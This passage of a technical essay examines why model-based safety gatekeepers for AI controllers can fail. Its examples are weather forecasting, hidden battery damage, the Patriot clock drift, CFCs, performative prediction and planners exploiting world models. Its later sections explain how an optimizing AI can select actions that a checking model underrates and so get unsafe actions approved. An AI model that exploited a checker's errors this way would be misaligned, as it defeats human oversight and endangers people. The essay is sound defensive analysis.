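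AIFS isn't better at forecasting everything. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared the two ensembles' forecasts of wind speed near the ground, before any statistical adjustment, and found the physics-based one substantially better at every forecast length. AIFS predicts the positions of tropical cyclones better than the physics-based model but makes the storms too weak. A port authority deciding whether to close the port could therefore be worse off using the model with the smaller average error.

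AIFS still depends on conventional assimilation for its starting state (Dance, 2025). In May 2026, ECMWF upgraded the conventional system to correct the atmosphere, ocean and sea ice together (ECMWF, 2026). The existing AIFS ensemble had performed worse in tests when it started from the new system's data, probably because it had adapted to the particular errors of the old analyses. ECMWF therefore fine-tuned a new version on the new data and introduced it on the same day as the upgrade. Improving the state estimate for a gatekeeper with a learned model could likewise make its predictions worse.

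ECMWF's GraphDOP avoids this dependence by forecasting directly from observations. It takes in satellite readings and local measurements and builds its own internal representation of the atmosphere. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) explains that it can predict what an instrument would measure at any place and time in the forecast window, even where there is no instrument. But *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) warns that such systems may be vulnerable to interruptions in the observations, recalibrated instruments and upgrades to the observing network. In a conventional system, the previous forecast can partly fill the gap when a satellite fails.

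The third and fourth weeks are still hard to forecast. Haiden and Chevallier found only a marginally significant improvement at that range in ECMWF's physics-based forecasts.

### Month-long forecasts made in hindsight

Most estimates put the limit for forecasting individual weather systems at two to three weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged this with GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind. They ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, and calculated how to change the starting state to reduce the error. They repeated this, gradually fitting a longer stretch of weather.

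They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The squared error ten days ahead fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they fitted 32 days of weather. By the common standard of a correlation above 0.6, these forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because finding the starting state requires knowing the following weeks' weather. At most, they show that a good enough starting state exists. Even that is uncertain, because the changes may have compensated for GraphCast's own errors instead of making the starting state more accurate. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, another learned model, its squared error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

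In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and adjusted the model instead. For each of 36 starting dates, they fitted a small correction to GraphCast's weights, again using the weather that followed.

| What they adjusted | Reduction in squared error over ten days |
|---|---|
| Starting state only | 79% |
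| Model only | 76% |
| Both | 80% |
| Model only, with a new correction for each day | 87% |

The first three results are so similar that we can't tell from the fit whether the state or the model was wrong. To separate the two kinds of error, Vonich and Hakim added a second model, Pangu-Weather, and accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts. With this check, the new starting states cut GraphCast's error by 31% instead of 79%, but they cut Pangu-Weather's by 21% instead of 14%. The two models may still share some errors, since both were trained on ERA5.

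Vonich and Hakim now doubt that their month-long forecasts are evidence of a longer predictability limit. Some of the improvement may come from overfitting, because the starting state alone contains 10.8 million adjustable numbers.

The same ambiguity affects any gatekeeper that judges its state estimate by how well the resulting predictions fit observations. A battery model that underestimates losses can fit a day of voltage readings fairly well if its estimate of the starting charge is too low. A second model with different weaknesses could help expose the mistake.

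### Why learned models miss the butterfly effect

Another reason to be careful about what GraphCast shows is that learned models mostly lack the rapid growth of tiny errors that causes the two-week limit, as in the experiment that Palmer described.

Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, looked for this growth in four learned ensemble models. At scales of about 400 kilometres, NeuralGCM-ENS forecasts started with less than a tenth of the physics-based ensemble's spread and didn't catch up quickly, as they should have. The other three models started with about as much spread as the physics-based ensemble, whose spread was already at its ceiling, so they had no room to show rapid growth at this scale. The comparison covers only one starting date.

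*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that coarse training data leave out the small, fast processes through which errors spread, so a network trained on such data learns their average effect on large-scale weather but not the error growth they cause. Pangu-Weather consists of four separately trained networks, which step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. With the 24-hour network, tiny errors grew slowly and the forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days. With the 1-hour network, tiny errors grew rapidly, much as in a physics-based model, and the forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

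The 1-hour network also has to feed its output back 24 times as often, so ordinary compounding could explain part of its poor result. Hassanzadeh and colleagues got better evidence from a simpler system, a set of equations by Lorenz with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks of the same design on data that varied in completeness. The network trained on only the slow variables, at long intervals, made forecast errors about a seventh as large as those of the network trained on all the data. But errors in its slow variables grew at only about an eighth of the true rate.

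The researchers also trained networks to predict past weather. A network trained on ERA5 made skilful predictions up to 6.5 days back, whereas a physical simulation run backwards diverges because reversed friction amplifies every small error. The network had evidently learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

If small errors in the real atmosphere grow as fast as theory predicts, no starting state should give an accurate forecast for a month. GraphCast lacks that growth, so it was easier to find starting states that kept its month-long forecasts on track. Vonich and Hakim suggested in their first paper that small-scale errors may matter less to large-scale weather than theorists think. Their forecasts did follow real weather, as recorded in ERA5, which supports this view. But in the follow-up, adjusting the model worked nearly as well as adjusting the starting state, which weakens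 the case for it and leaves the true limit of forecasting unsettled.

For an engineer building a gatekeeper, the network that predicts best may be the worst one for measuring how fast errors grow. Comparing past forecasts with what happened gives a safer estimate.

### Which of these advantages a gatekeeper would have

Weather centres correct their models often relative to how fast the errors grow. If errors double every two days, they grow by only about 19% in the 12 hours between corrections. If errors in another system doubled every minute, its gatekeeper would need a correction every 15 seconds to limit their growth to the same percentage. The ratio of the correction interval to the doubling time matters more than the number of observations or the size of the model.

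Forecasters also know the equations of motion for air, so three observations for every hundred numbers can be enough. The learned models benefit from them indirectly, because a physics-based model helped produce the ERA5 data they trained on. Nobody has comparable equations for how households respond to a new electricity price, so a gatekeeper for a power grid would have to measure household demand much more densely or allow for a wide range of responses.

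A weather forecast does not change the atmosphere, so even after a bad forecast, the next observations correct the estimate and give a fair test of the model. But when a gatekeeper approves a bad action, the action changes the system the gatekeeper is trying to track and may damage it before the next measurement.

A gatekeeper that limits power-line temperatures would be in the position closest to that of weather forecasters. The physics of heating is well known, sensors can report every few seconds, and errors fade on their own. Unlike forecasters, the gatekeeper would act on the system it predicts, but the known physics covers how current affects temperature. A gatekeeper that sets electricity prices would have none of these advantages in predicting how its customers behave.

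## Harm that builds up in variables the model leaves out

Weather forecasters can correct their models because nearly everything that matters to a forecast eventually affects an observation, but a gatekeeper's actions may slowly change something that matters for safety and affects no sensor. The gatekeeper's predictions can then all come true while the system moves steadily towards an accident.

### Five hundred approved actions

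Suppose the grid battery's model has one variable, the charge x. The model predicts x perfectly, and a sensor measures it perfectly. But every charge or discharge also does a little permanent damage, z, to the battery's cells, and the model leaves this out. Once z exceeds 5, the cells can short-circuit and catch fire. The real system is

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)

z(t+1) = z(t) + 0.01,

where u is the energy that the action adds or removes.

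The gatekeeper checks that x will stay within its limits, and x always does. After 100 actions z is 1, and after 500 it is 5 and the margin is gone. The 501st action still passes the check. At one action every five minutes, this takes less than two days. Neither a longer check horizon nor a better model of the charge would help, because the one-step error in x is already zero. The fallback could stop the damage by leaving the battery idle, but the gatekeeper never triggers it because every action passes the check.

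Damage that heals slowly can be just as dangerous. If the cells repaired 0.1% of the damage at every step, z would pass 5 after about 690 actions and eventually level off at 10. They would have to repair at least 0.2% per step to keep z from exceeding 5.

### Why no filter can find the damage

Engineers use the *observability matrix* to test whether a system's measurements determine its state. As in the test for detectability, A advances the state by one step and H maps the state to the measurements. The observability matrix stacks H, HA, HA² and so on, with one block for each state variable. The measurements determine the state only if the rank of this matrix, its number of independent columns, equals the number of state variables.

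For the battery, the state is (x, z), and H is (1, 0) because the sensor responds only to x. A leaves both variables as they are, apart from the known additions, so HA is also (1, 0). Both rows of the observability matrix are therefore (1, 0). The column for z is all zeros, so the rank is 1 instead of 2. Further readings would only add more rows of (1, 0).

A new battery and one with z at 4.99 give the same readings for the same actions as long as both keep working. So any method that uses only those readings and actions, whether a Kalman filter or a neural network trained on a million batteries, must give the same answer for both.

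An engineer who knew about the damage could put a limit on it by counting actions, without measuring it. If each action adds between 0.008 and 0.012, a set-valued model gives an upper limit on total damage of 0.012 times the number of actions, and the gatekeeper can safely approve 416 actions on a new battery. The fire happens because z is both unmeasured and missing from the model.

### When the damage leaves a trace

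Few real variables are hidden this completely. Suppose damaged cells leak a little charge, so that the battery loses c·z at every step. The observability matrix then has rows (1, 0) and (1, −c). Its rank is 2 for any nonzero c, so in principle the readings determine z. But a filter can estimate z only if its model includes z and the leak's effect on the readings is large enough to distinguish from noise.

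The Kalman filter for the leaking battery had a disturbance variance Q of 0.01, a sensor variance R of 0.04 and a gain of about 0.39. If c is 0.001, the battery loses 0.005 megawatt-hours per step by the time z reaches 5. The average residual is then 0.005/0.39, or about 0.013 megawatt-hours, while noise alone makes a typical residual of 0.26. The leak throws off the filter's estimate of the charge by only 0.008 megawatt-hours on average. The filter has no term for damage, so it treats the leak as part of the random disturbance and still passes ordinary tests of accuracy.

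The filter might instead estimate the leak as an extra variable, which was the earlier remedy for a faulty model. Over 500 actions, its estimate rises from zero to nearly 0.005. The residuals centre on zero again and the one-hour forecasts improve. The only remaining sign of damage is the estimate itself, which has moved slightly within its permitted range. An engineer who looked at it would probably take it for the ordinary self-discharge of an ageing battery.

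### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Scud missile. The Scud hit an army barracks and killed 28 Americans. The US General Accounting Office investigated for Congress and traced the failure to a timing error that grew for as long as the system was running (*Patriot Missile Defense*, 1992).

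After detecting a possible Scud, the Patriot's radar used the missile's velocity and the time to predict where it would appear next. The radar then looked only in that area, called the range gate. The system's clock counted tenths of a second, and the computer converted this count into seconds with only 24 bits of precision, which made the result slightly too small. The error was about a ten-millionth of a second per tick, which adds up to about a third of a second over the 3.6 million ticks in 100 hours.

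| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the gate had shifted by half, and the system could no longer track a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. The Patriot's designers had expected it to operate for only a few hours in one place, and a test of that length would have shown nothing alarming.

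Unlike the damage in the first battery example, this error was visible well before it did harm, because the target moved away from the centre of the gate. But the Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders decided against portable ones because they feared these might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and on 11 February the US Army learned from their data of a 20% shift after 8 hours. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so multiplication gives the 20-hour limit.

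GAO found that Army officials never did this calculation, because they assumed that nobody ran the system that long. They released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds, and doing so every ten hours would have kept the shift to about a quarter of the gate. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack and two weeks after the Army learned of the drift.

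### Chlorofluorocarbons

Early refrigerators used flammable or poisonous gases. In 1930 the US Bureau of Mines tested a replacement, one of the compounds now known as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). *Toxicity of Dichloro-Difluoro Methane* (Sayers, Yant and colleagues, 1930) explains that the developers focused mainly on health and explosion hazards because they aimed to reduce them. The manufacturer chose the compound for commercial use before the Bureau had finished its study, based on the Bureau's results so far and preliminary results from another laboratory.

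The tests were right about those hazards. But the chemical stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also kept them from breaking down in the lower atmosphere. By the early 1970s, the air held roughly as much of them as industry had ever produced. The British scientist James Lovelock measured this amount and wrote in *Nature* in 1973 that the compounds posed "no conceivable hazard", a statement he later found to be completely wrong, according to the Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved*.

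That same year, the chemist Sherwood Rowland asked the US Atomic Energy Commission, which funded his laboratory, to let him study what eventually happens to these nearly inert compounds. Rowland (1987) recalls that the work began when Mario Molina joined his group. The two found that ultraviolet light breaks CFCs apart in the stratosphere and starts a long chain reaction that destroys ozone, the gas that shields the ground from most of that light.

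Lovelock had already measured the hidden variable, but the measurement reassured him because he didn't know the variable was connected to any harm. A gatekeeper could make the same mistake with a quantity that its sensors track accurately but its specification doesn't limit.

### What happened to the low ozone readings

In May 1985, Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a large springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica. According to many textbooks, NASA's satellites had recorded the loss earlier, but its software had discarded the low readings as errors. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt, who used to tell this story, concluded in *What did NASA know?* (Gavin, 2017) that the story was mostly true but that it left out the fact that NASA scientists had noticed the readings.

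*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) gives an account from inside NASA. The software compared satellite readings with 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, whose total ozone ranged from 200 to 650 Dobson units. (At 100 units, all the ozone overhead would form a layer one millimetre thick at ground level.) The software flagged values far outside this range because it couldn't process them reliably.

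Because of a backlog, NASA did not process the October 1983 readings until June 1984. The team spotted the jump in flagged values within hours. They first suspected the ageing satellite, ruled that out, and then compared the readings with those from a ground station at the South Pole. The station's values were about twice as high and looked normal, but they were wrong because its operators had read the wrong channels on the instrument. The station's data from the next season confirmed the satellite's readings in October 1984, and the team submitted a conference summary in December.

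Farman gave a less favourable account in an interview quoted in the comments under Schmidt's post, saying that NASA had flagged about 70% of one October's data without anyone looking at it. Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own organisation, but the conference summary supports their version because it predates Farman's paper by five months.

An earlier oddity did go unexplained. In *Discovering the ozone hole*, Kleespies (2015) describes plotting where NASA's software had failed on satellite data from 1970 and 1971. One kind of failure, unreasonably low ozone, occurred mostly over Antarctica. When he showed the plots at a team meeting in 1978, the senior scientists discussed them for most of an hour without reaching a conclusion. Kleespies considers the pattern an early sign of ozone destruction. That is doubtful, because the data predate the ozone hole by about a decade, but the team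 could not have known that without investigating.

The scientists' expectations made the real ozone loss harder to recognise. Bhartia and McPeters write that models predicted a global decline of about 1% per decade, which would show up first at an altitude of about 40 kilometres. The large loss over Antarctica was much faster than predicted and in a different place. Many state estimators likewise reject readings that are nearly impossible under their model. An engineer can at least make the system count these rejections and raise an alarm when the share of rejected readings jumps.

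### Testing the defences

The filter's estimate of the leak is an example of a *disturbance state*, an extra variable that stands for whatever the model is missing. It can recover the total effect of the missing causes on x but can't separate them. Cell damage, ordinary self-discharge and a current meter with a constant bias would all change the predicted charge in the same way. The estimate is still useful as an alarm if the engineer decides in advance how large a change requires investigation. But it stays at zero if the damage doesn't affect x at all.

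Another defence is to add up the residuals. Random errors partly cancel, so after n steps their sum is typically only √n times as large as one of them. Small deviations in the same direction accumulate without cancelling. In the battery, the deviation grows with z, so its sum grows with the square of n. The table shows the results at action 500 for two sizes of leak.

| Leak per unit of damage (c) | Average residual | Sum of residuals, in standard deviations |
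|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.13 | 5.6 |

With the larger leak, the sum passes four standard deviations at about action 400, even if no single residual looks unusual. That leaves 100 actions to respond. With the smaller leak, the fire starts before the sum gets that high. A better charge sensor wouldn't change this, because the strength of the signal depends on Q, the random disturbances to the charge, and not on R, the sensor noise. Raising Q from 0.01 to 1 to allow for a poor model would also weaken the signal from the larger leak to 0.6. The test should use a fixed copy of the model with a realistic Q, because a filter that keeps adapting will cancel the deviation before it adds up.

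Practical versions of this test, known as CUSUM tests, subtract a small allowance from each residual and never let the sum fall below zero. This prevents false alarms from noise, but the test may never detect a deviation that stays smaller than the allowance.

An energy balance avoids the problem of random disturbances by comparing the metered energy going in and out with the change in stored charge. Differences between planned and actual delivery therefore don't affect it. With the smaller leak, the battery has lost about 1.25 megawatt-hours by action 500. At most 83 megawatt-hours can have passed through the meters by then, so a 0.5% metering error would be about 0.4 megawatt-hours. The balance could therefore reveal a leak that the residual test misses. But batteries always lose some energy as heat, and if the engineer knows that loss only to within 2% of the energy passing through, the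 uncertainty is 1.7 megawatt-hours, which is too large for the balance to reveal the leak.

Balances have worked on a global scale. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, reported that emissions of the gas had risen despite a worldwide production ban since 2010. Scientists detected the rise because the amount of the gas in the air was falling more slowly than it should have. By 2019 emissions had fallen back to about their level of a decade earlier. This method works only for things that obey a conservation law, such as chlorine or energy, so it can't track a variable like customers' trust in a grid operator.

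An audit can directly measure quantities outside the model, for example by opening a few of the battery's cells every month. The Israeli recorders and Farman's ground station both did this. But an audit can be wrong, as the South Pole station was. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the failure rates of independent safeguards multiply, so two audits that each miss one problem in ten would together miss one in a hundred. Audits designed by the same experts are unlikely to be fully independent, because the experts will tend to overlook the same things each time.

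Audits also have to continue for as long as the harm can build up. NOAA (2026) reports that weather increased ozone loss this year, although the long-term recovery is still on track, so a short record could easily mislead. Yet *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, 2026) reports a warning from the World Meteorological Organization that the ability to track this recovery is disappearing.

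An engineer can keep a test battery a few hundred actions ahead of every battery in service, so that any damage shows up there first. This kind of audit doesn't require anyone to guess what the model leaves out. The US Army ran a similar endurance test on the Patriot after the war. The method works for harm that each copy suffers separately, but it would not have worked for CFCs, because there is only one atmosphere.

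The last defence is to limit the total effect. Requiring an inspection of the cells after every 400 actions would prevent the fire even if nobody had suspected damage, provided the inspection could reveal it. Nobody can calculate that limit without knowing about z, but the engineer could start from the amount of use that similar batteries have survived and raise the limit slowly.

When many systems contribute to the same harm, the limit has to cover their combined contribution. No single refrigerator contained enough CFCs to matter, so the Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, limits the production of these chemicals worldwide. Even so, the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that factories using some of them as ingredients release more than expected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes new research suggesting that these emissions and space debris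 could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

The right limit also depends on how long the harm takes to reverse. Restarting a Patriot took at most 90 seconds. Ozone over Antarctica should return to its 1980 level in about 2066 under current policies, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. An operator who waits for the first sign of harm can restart a Patriot quickly, but the ozone layer would take decades to recover.

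### Can anyone know that nothing is missing?

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" requires the model to cover every effect relevant to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the model doesn't have to describe the whole world, because the detail it needs depends on the specification and on how people use the system. This makes the requirement more realistic, but a model can meet it and still leave out a disaster. A 1930 specification for refrigerators, written to prevent poisoning and explosions, would not have mentioned ozone, so a model without stratospheric chemistry would have met the requirement.

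That model would have been inadequate under a broader specification, such as one that forbids serious harm to people, but nobody at the time could have discovered this by reviewing it. The paper's suggestions include testing a model against published science and having experts audit it. In early 1973, a model that treated CFCs as harmless would probably have passed both checks, even if the auditor had been Lovelock, who was one of the people best qualified to do it.

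The paper also suggests using many possible models, weighted by how well they explain the data. This helps if at least one model includes the missing variable and the data can distinguish it from the rest. In the first battery example, the data can't do this because a model with hidden damage and one without it predict the same readings for 500 actions. Bayes' rule therefore leaves their probabilities unchanged, and an engineer who began with a 10% suspicion of hidden damage should be just as suspicious after 500 successful predictions. A cautious gatekeeper could still act on that 10%, but only if someone had thought of the possibility.

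For models based on the laws of physics, Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the specification should also keep the system within the conditions where those laws are known to be accurate. The same idea could apply to hidden variables if the conditions included total use as well as the current state. The battery stayed within its normal range of charge, but its total use eventually exceeded that of any battery its engineers had examined.

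An auditor can easily verify that engineers inspected 50 similar batteries after 400 actions and found no damage, but can't verify the broader claim that a model includes everything relevant. The gatekeeper can also use the 400 actions as a limit. The first AI system to run a national grid would have no similar predecessors to inspect, so its operators would have to set the early limits largely by judgement.

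## How acting on a model makes its errors worse

Even a model that includes every relevant variable can be wrong more often in operation than in tests. The error bounds in earlier sections all depend on the one-step error ε, which engineers usually estimate from recorded data. A central dispute about long guarantees is whether that estimate still holds once a system acts on the model. Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive accuracy alone can't establish safety. Even without any intent to deceive, the system's actions can lead to situations that the test data hardly cover, and its planner can select the actions that the model misjudges.

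### Going where the data are thin

Suppose a model of a grid battery is right about everything except strong discharges on very hot days, which it always gets wrong. If these make up one in 1,000 recorded actions, the model's error rate in tests is 0.1%. If a new controller chooses such discharges one time in five, the error rate rises to 20%, even though the battery's physics hasn't changed.

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what this does to a controller that engineers design from a model fitted once to fixed data. Let E be the model's average error on those data. Let c(new) be the largest ratio between how often the new controller takes some action in some state and how often the data contain it, which is 200 for the battery. Let c(ref) be the same ratio for any other controller the engineer might compare it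 with. Then

extra cost of the new controller ≤ planning error + M·E·(c(new) + c(ref))/2,

where M is a constant that grows with the square of the time horizon. The engineer can't know c(new) in advance, because it depends on a controller that doesn't exist yet. Ross and Bagnell expect it to be large in practice. Where data are scarce, the model may badly underestimate the cost of an action, and this attracts the controller to it.

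Their remedy is to keep refitting the model to the states that the controller visits:

1. Fit a first model and compute a good controller for it.
2. Run that controller in the real system. Take half of the new data from these runs and half from a fixed source of exploration, such as an expert's flights.
3. Refit the model to all the data so far.
4. Compute a new controller for the new model, and repeat.

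With this method, c(new) drops out of the bound, leaving only c(ref). The guarantee covers the best controller of the series, or a random mixture of all of them, but not necessarily the last one. It requires that some model of the chosen type fit all the collected data well, and that the planner find a nearly optimal controller for each model. The exploration data must also cover what a good controller would do, and over many rounds the fitting method must do about as well on average as the best single model in hindsight.

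Ross and Bagnell tested the method on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables, which learned to hover and to circle with its nose pointing at the centre. They tried three sources of exploration data and repeated each experiment 20 times. With all three sources, the iterative method beat the one-off fit, and it eventually beat the expert controller at hovering. An older method, which used the expert's flights only in the first round, stopped improving after a small gain.

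The method learns from the mistakes that flawed controllers make in the real system. A simulated crash does no harm, but on a real grid the gatekeeper should block many of the mistaken actions, so the method would still have little data about them.

### When people adapt to the model

Unlike the helicopter's physics, people often change in response to what a controller does. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give the example of a bank that expects a customer to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call such predictions *performative*. Economists call a version of this the Lucas critique, after a 1976 paper which warned that policies based on a model of the economy can fail when people adapt to them.

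Engineers usually respond by refitting the model to the latest data, but each refit changes people's behavior again. Suppose an AI sets the price of electricity from a forecast of evening demand. A higher forecast raises the price, so households use s megawatts less for every extra megawatt in the forecast. The forecast is correct only if it is 100 megawatts. After each round, the engineer uses the resulting demand as the next forecast.

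| Round | Forecast if s = 0.5 | Forecast if s = 1.2 | Forecast if s = 1.2, fitted to the last two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 95 | 88 | 88 |
| 3 | 102.5 | 114.4 | 101.2 |
| 4 | 98.8 | 82.7 | 106.5 |
| 5 | 100.6 | 120.7 | 95.4 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 48.4 | 101.6 |

Refitting halves the error each round when s = 0.5 but makes it 20% larger each round when s = 1.2, even though every refit is perfectly accurate about the previous round.

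Perdomo and colleagues proved that, in general, repeated refitting converges to a single *stable* model, one that further refitting would leave unchanged, if s is less than γ/β. Here s is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model, β limits how sharply the slope of the model's loss function can change, and γ is that function's minimum upward curvature. For the squared error in this example, β and γ are equal, so s has to be below 1. sβ/γ acts like the growth factor L, but from one refit to the next. With limited data, the proof requires s to be below half of γ/β.

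For each of the three conditions, Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which refitting never settles because that condition fails. A stable model may not even exist. For example, if all households switch off their heating when the forecast reaches a certain level, a low forecast produces high demand and a high forecast produces low demand, so the refitted model alternates between the two forever.

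Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that refitting to data from several earlier rounds converges in a wider class of problems than refitting to the latest round alone. In the last column of the table, using two rounds instead of one is enough to make the errors shrink.

A stable model can still be a bad one, since the bank's model could be stable because it correctly predicts the defaults that its own interest rates cause. The theory also assumes that people's response depends only on the current model, so returning to an old model would restore the old behavior. But households that bought electric cars because night-time power was cheap won't sell them as soon as the price goes up.

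### Why the best-looking action disappoints

Choosing the action with the best prediction can select for large errors even if the situations and the people stay the same. Suppose 1,000 possible actions would all heat a power line to the same temperature, and the model's prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A planner that minimizes temperature picks the action with the lowest prediction. Since the true temperatures are equal, this is the action whose temperature the model underestimates most, by about 3.2σ on average.

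| Number of equally good actions | How much the model overrates the best-looking one, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85σ |
| 10 | 1.5σ |
| 100 | 2.5σ |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9σ |

The figure for three comes from a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler, quoted in the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*. If σ is 1 °C, an engineer who tests the model on random actions will correctly find a typical error of 1 °C and no bias, but the chosen action will still leave the line about 3.2 °C hotter than the model predicted.

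The effect is smaller when some actions really are better than others. If their true temperatures vary with a standard deviation of 3σ, the model overrates the chosen action by only about 1σ. *Search or Scoring?* (2026), a study of planners that use visual world models, points out that errors shared by all the actions don't affect the choice. It also finds that when errors differ greatly between actions, a larger search mainly improves the predicted score, not the real one.

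Standard checks can miss the problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) studied models for matching refugees with places to live. The models passed the usual tests of accuracy and calibration, but the large, stable gains they predicted from better matching were entirely spurious. A model can be accurate overall and still overestimate a few cases, and an optimizer picks those cases.

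### How a pass threshold selects errors

A gatekeeper that only passes or rejects actions also selects for the model's errors. Suppose the limit for the line is 90 °C, σ is again 1 °C, and an action would actually heat the line to 92 °C. The action passes only if the model underestimates the temperature by at least 2 °C, which happens 2.3% of the time. The gatekeeper is wrong about every such action it passes, and the model underestimates their temperatures by 2.4 °C on average.

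How often approved actions turn out to be unsafe therefore depends on what the AI proposes. If 10% of its proposals would heat the line to 92 °C and the rest to 88 °C, about 0.3% of the approved actions will break the limit. Now suppose the engineer trains the AI to earn more money, which it can do by running the line hotter. If 90% of its proposals would then heat the line to 92 °C, about 17% of the approved actions will break the limit, even though the gatekeeper and its model haven't changed.

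A safety margin helps, but it has to grow with the number of actions the AI can try. For one action that would really reach the limit, a margin of 2.3σ keeps the chance of a wrong approval to about 1%. If the AI can try 1,000 such actions, the margin has to be about 4.3σ to keep the chance of any wrong approval that low. These figures assume normally distributed errors, but a learned model may make very large errors much more often than a normal distribution predicts.

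If the AI plans with its own model and the gatekeeper uses a separate one to check only the action the AI rates highest, selecting that action biases the gatekeeper's estimate only to the extent that the two models share errors. When their errors are independent, the gatekeeper's model doesn't overrate the chosen action on average, but with a correlation of 0.8 it overrates it by about 2.6σ. If the AI can submit a new proposal after each rejection, the retries also select for actions that the gatekeeper's model overrates. Limiting the number of retries would reduce this effect.

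### Planners that exploit learned models

Researchers in reinforcement learning call this effect *model exploitation*. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), the phrase became established after papers by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2018 and by Michael Janner and colleagues in 2019, though control researchers had been describing the problem since the 1990s.

Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) measured this effect directly in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*. Their planner starts with a random plan and repeatedly adjusts it in whatever direction most reduces the predicted distance to the goal. They ran its plans for 50 maze tasks in the true simulator and compared the real distance to the goal with the predicted one. The predicted distance fell steadily, but the real distance did not. A second planner, which samples many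 plans and keeps refining the best ones, showed almost no gap. A wide search therefore doesn't always exploit a model's errors, perhaps because its plans stay closer to the training data.

The researchers then tried two ways of retraining the model. In the first, which was close to Ross and Bagnell's method, they ran the planner's plans in the simulator and trained the model on what happened. In the second, they trained it on recorded data with small changes to the states and actions, chosen to make its predictions as wrong as possible.

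| Model and planner | Success in a maze | Success pushing a block | Success getting past a wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, gradual adjustment | 68% | 76% | 80% |
| Retrained on the planner's own plans | 88% | 76% | 80% |
| Retrained on the altered data | 98% | 92% | 96% |
| Original model, sampling planner | 92% | 92% | 82% |

Retraining on the planner's own plans helped in only one of the three tasks and didn't reduce the gap. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that more data alone won't fix this kind of planner. They think the main problem is that small changes to a plan can change the model's predictions abruptly, which leaves many false optima where the planner can get stuck. This result is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's theorem, which assumes the planner finds nearly optimal plans.

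In another experiment, retraining the world model on the planner's real attempts worked better. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, trained a planner inside a fixed world model to make a robot arm move a cube. They examined the planner's failures and found that the model predicted the cube would stick to the arm even when the grasp had missed. They retrained the model on the planner's real attempts, then retrained the planner. Success rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with one world model and from 85.3% to 93.3% with another. Doing nothing succeeds 56% of the time on this task, so the second gain is larger than it looks. Sommer and Schilling say that retraining reduces the planner's exploitation of model errors but doesn't eliminate it, and that nobody yet knows when the exploitation will return.

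Missed grasps also distort tests of robot controllers. *DreamTrue* (2026) used a conventional world model to evaluate four controllers on three tasks requiring two arms, by predicting the results of 240 recorded action sequences. The model often predicted success after a failed grasp, so it overrated the weakest controllers most. The fitted trend implies that a controller that always fails would appear to succeed about 9% of the time. The paper's own model reduced the average error in the estimated success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

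Other results are more encouraging. *WoVR+* (2026) compared success rates in a learned model with those of real robots, using 120 attempts in each for six pairs of tasks and controllers, and found a correlation of 0.97. But the paper made this comparison before using the model to improve a controller, so it doesn't show how accurate the model would be afterwards. *Dream-MPC* (2026) did test an optimized controller, on a simulated two-link pendulum, and found little difference between predicted and actual rewards. The paper suggests that a short prediction horizon and replanning at every step probably kept the controller from exploiting the model's errors.

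Theory also gives a reason to expect some exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a model as exploitable if it ranks two controllers in the opposite order from their real performance. If the engineer can adjust a controller slightly in any direction, some adjustment will improve the predicted result and worsen the real one, unless the model always ranks controllers correctly or rates them all the same. The proof covers systems with finitely many states and actions. It doesn't show that a planner will find such an adjustment or that the harm will be large.

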